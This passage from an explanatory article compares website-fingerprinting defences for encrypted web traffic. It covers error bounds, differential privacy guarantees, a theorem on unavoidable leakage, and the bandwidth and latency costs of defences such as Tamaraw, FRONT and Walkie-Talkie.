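0.99 × (1 − √(1 − 0.909)) ≈ 69%

so no classifier could be right more than about 31% of the time. Cherubin's estimate for Tamaraw was almost exactly this. For WTF-PAD, his lowest possible error was 48.6%, which implies a maximum accuracy of 51.4%.

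A year later, DF was 90.7% accurate against WTF-PAD. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the websites differed and Cherubin's version of WTF-PAD added about four times as much padding. But they illustrate two conditions on his method.

The estimate applies only to the chosen features. Cherubin used hand-designed features, while DF learned its own from the sequence of packets. He had found that hand-designed features improved little after 2014 and suggested that they might be close to a limit, but DF's success makes that less likely.

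The method also needs enough recordings. With too few, even the closest match to a new recording may be poor, so the nearest-neighbour classifier makes extra mistakes and the defence looks stronger than it is. Cherubin had 90 recordings of each page, compared with 1,000 per site in most of the DF experiments. He checked that his estimates were levelling off as he added data, but no theorem establishes how much is enough without further assumptions about the traffic.

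Extracting features can't add information, so estimating the minimum error from complete packet records would, in principle, avoid the choice of features. But complete records vary so much that the estimate would need far more data. When Cherubin tried it, the estimated minimum error was higher than his estimate from features, which would be impossible if both estimates were accurate.

He also estimated how well an attacker could tell one particular page from all the others, where guessing is wrong 50% of the time. With Tamaraw, the lowest possible error averaged 12.7% across pages but was only 2.9% for the most exposed page.

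### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy sets a limit through the way a program adds randomness, so nobody has to estimate it from recordings. For any two inputs x and x′ that the guarantee covers, and any set S of possible outputs, the program must satisfy

P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given x′) + δ

A small ε means that the two inputs produce similar outputs, and δ allows a small departure from the rule. If δ is 0 and the two inputs are equally likely, no observer can identify which input produced an output with accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

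One of the tools in the toy case tossed a coin to decide whether "moreover" would appear in each of a random half of the texts, and left the others unchanged. A text that had the word keeps it 75% of the time, and a text that didn't have it gains it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No classifier can determine with more than 75% accuracy whether the original text had the word.

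The guarantee also limits the effect of outside information. With δ = 0, an observation can multiply the odds between two inputs by at most e^ε. If someone already thinks site A is three times as likely as site B, an observation with ε = 1 can raise that to at most about eight times, so they can't rule B out. A k-Same picture, by contrast, can let an observer rule out everyone outside the group, so knowing who was abroad can be enough to identify Alice.

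NetShaper applies this idea to network traffic. Liu and colleagues describe it as the first system to treat this kind of leakage as a differential privacy problem, which lets an operator weigh a stated level of privacy against its overhead. Hiding larger differences between traffic streams generally requires more noise, which on a network means more dummy data, more delay or both.

Repeated visits weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. If a user visits the same site five times with ε = 1 each time, the combined guarantee is ε = 5. That no longer rules out an attacker who is right 99% of the time, although a real attacker may do much worse.

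### How much a limited budget can hide

There can also be a mathematical limit on what the defender can hide. In the bell-curve example of repeated retraining, the evader couldn't shift the second feature far enough to close the gap between the two classes. *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proves something similar for many websites at once. Suppose a site differs from the average of the others by Δ on some measurement, and a defence can move any site's traffic by at most B in the same units. At least Δ − 2B of the difference remains, less whatever the network itself blurs. If the remaining difference is above zero for even one site, every possible defence within that limit leaks some information.

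Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes about 6.6 bits of information. Three simple measurements of each page load, including the share of incoming packets and the average gap between packets, leaked 1.14 bits without a defence. They still leaked 0.45 bits with the FRONT defence, 0.48 with TrafficSliver and 0.59 with WTF-PAD.

The theorem itself guarantees much less. It gives a minimum of only 0.0036 bits for FRONT and no minimum for TrafficSliver, which changes the traffic too much for the theorem to apply. Even for undefended traffic, it implies an accuracy of at least 1.11%, barely above the 1.05% expected from guessing and far below DF's 98%. The result is stronger for some individual sites. Under FRONT, a classifier that only has to recognise the most distinctive site could be right at least 64% of the time, if visits to that site and visits to all the others count equally.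 Liu and colleagues call these calculations a stress test rather than a certificate because they had to assume values for some properties of the network.

The word "inevitability" in the title therefore applies only to defences that limit how much delay and traffic they add. A defence that sent the same traffic for every page would leak nothing, but it would make every page as slow as the slowest and as large as the largest.

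The same researchers measured separately how much an attacker learns from packet size, direction and timing, which helps explain why defences with lower overhead fail. Tor's equal-sized cells already hide packet size. FRONT reduced the leakage from direction by 63%, but timing still leaked 0.021 bits that direction didn't. This amount is small and was measured with simple statistics, but a classifier that uses timing can benefit from it however well the defence disguises direction.

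### The price of a guarantee

k-Same removes detail from faces. When Newton and colleagues averaged two faces, the pixel values changed about 15% as much as when they blacked the faces out, and both methods gave the same 50% limit. A larger k protects people better but makes them look more alike. Averaging faces that aren't exactly aligned also leaves ghostly double features. Gross and Sweeney describe a later version that averages the parameters of a face model instead of the pixels, which gives much clearer pictures with the same 1/k limit.

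Defences for web traffic use extra bandwidth and make pages load more slowly. Walkie-Talkie has the lowest overhead of these defences, adding 31% to the traffic and 34% to loading times in the tests that *Deep Fingerprinting* reports. It also needs an up-to-date database of burst patterns, and it does not protect a page that has no decoy. Adaptive Tamaraw with k = 7 and L = 100 increases the loading time of a ten-second page to about 17 seconds and sends 144 dummy packets for every 100 real ones.

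At that setting, the limit on accuracy is 45%. Mockingbird, which has no proven limit, held retrained DF to between 42% and 58% accuracy with less than half as much padding. Against the attacks tried so far, a user might see little benefit from Adaptive Tamaraw's extra padding. It mainly protects against better future classifiers, which matters most to someone whose traffic an eavesdropper may record now and analyse years later.
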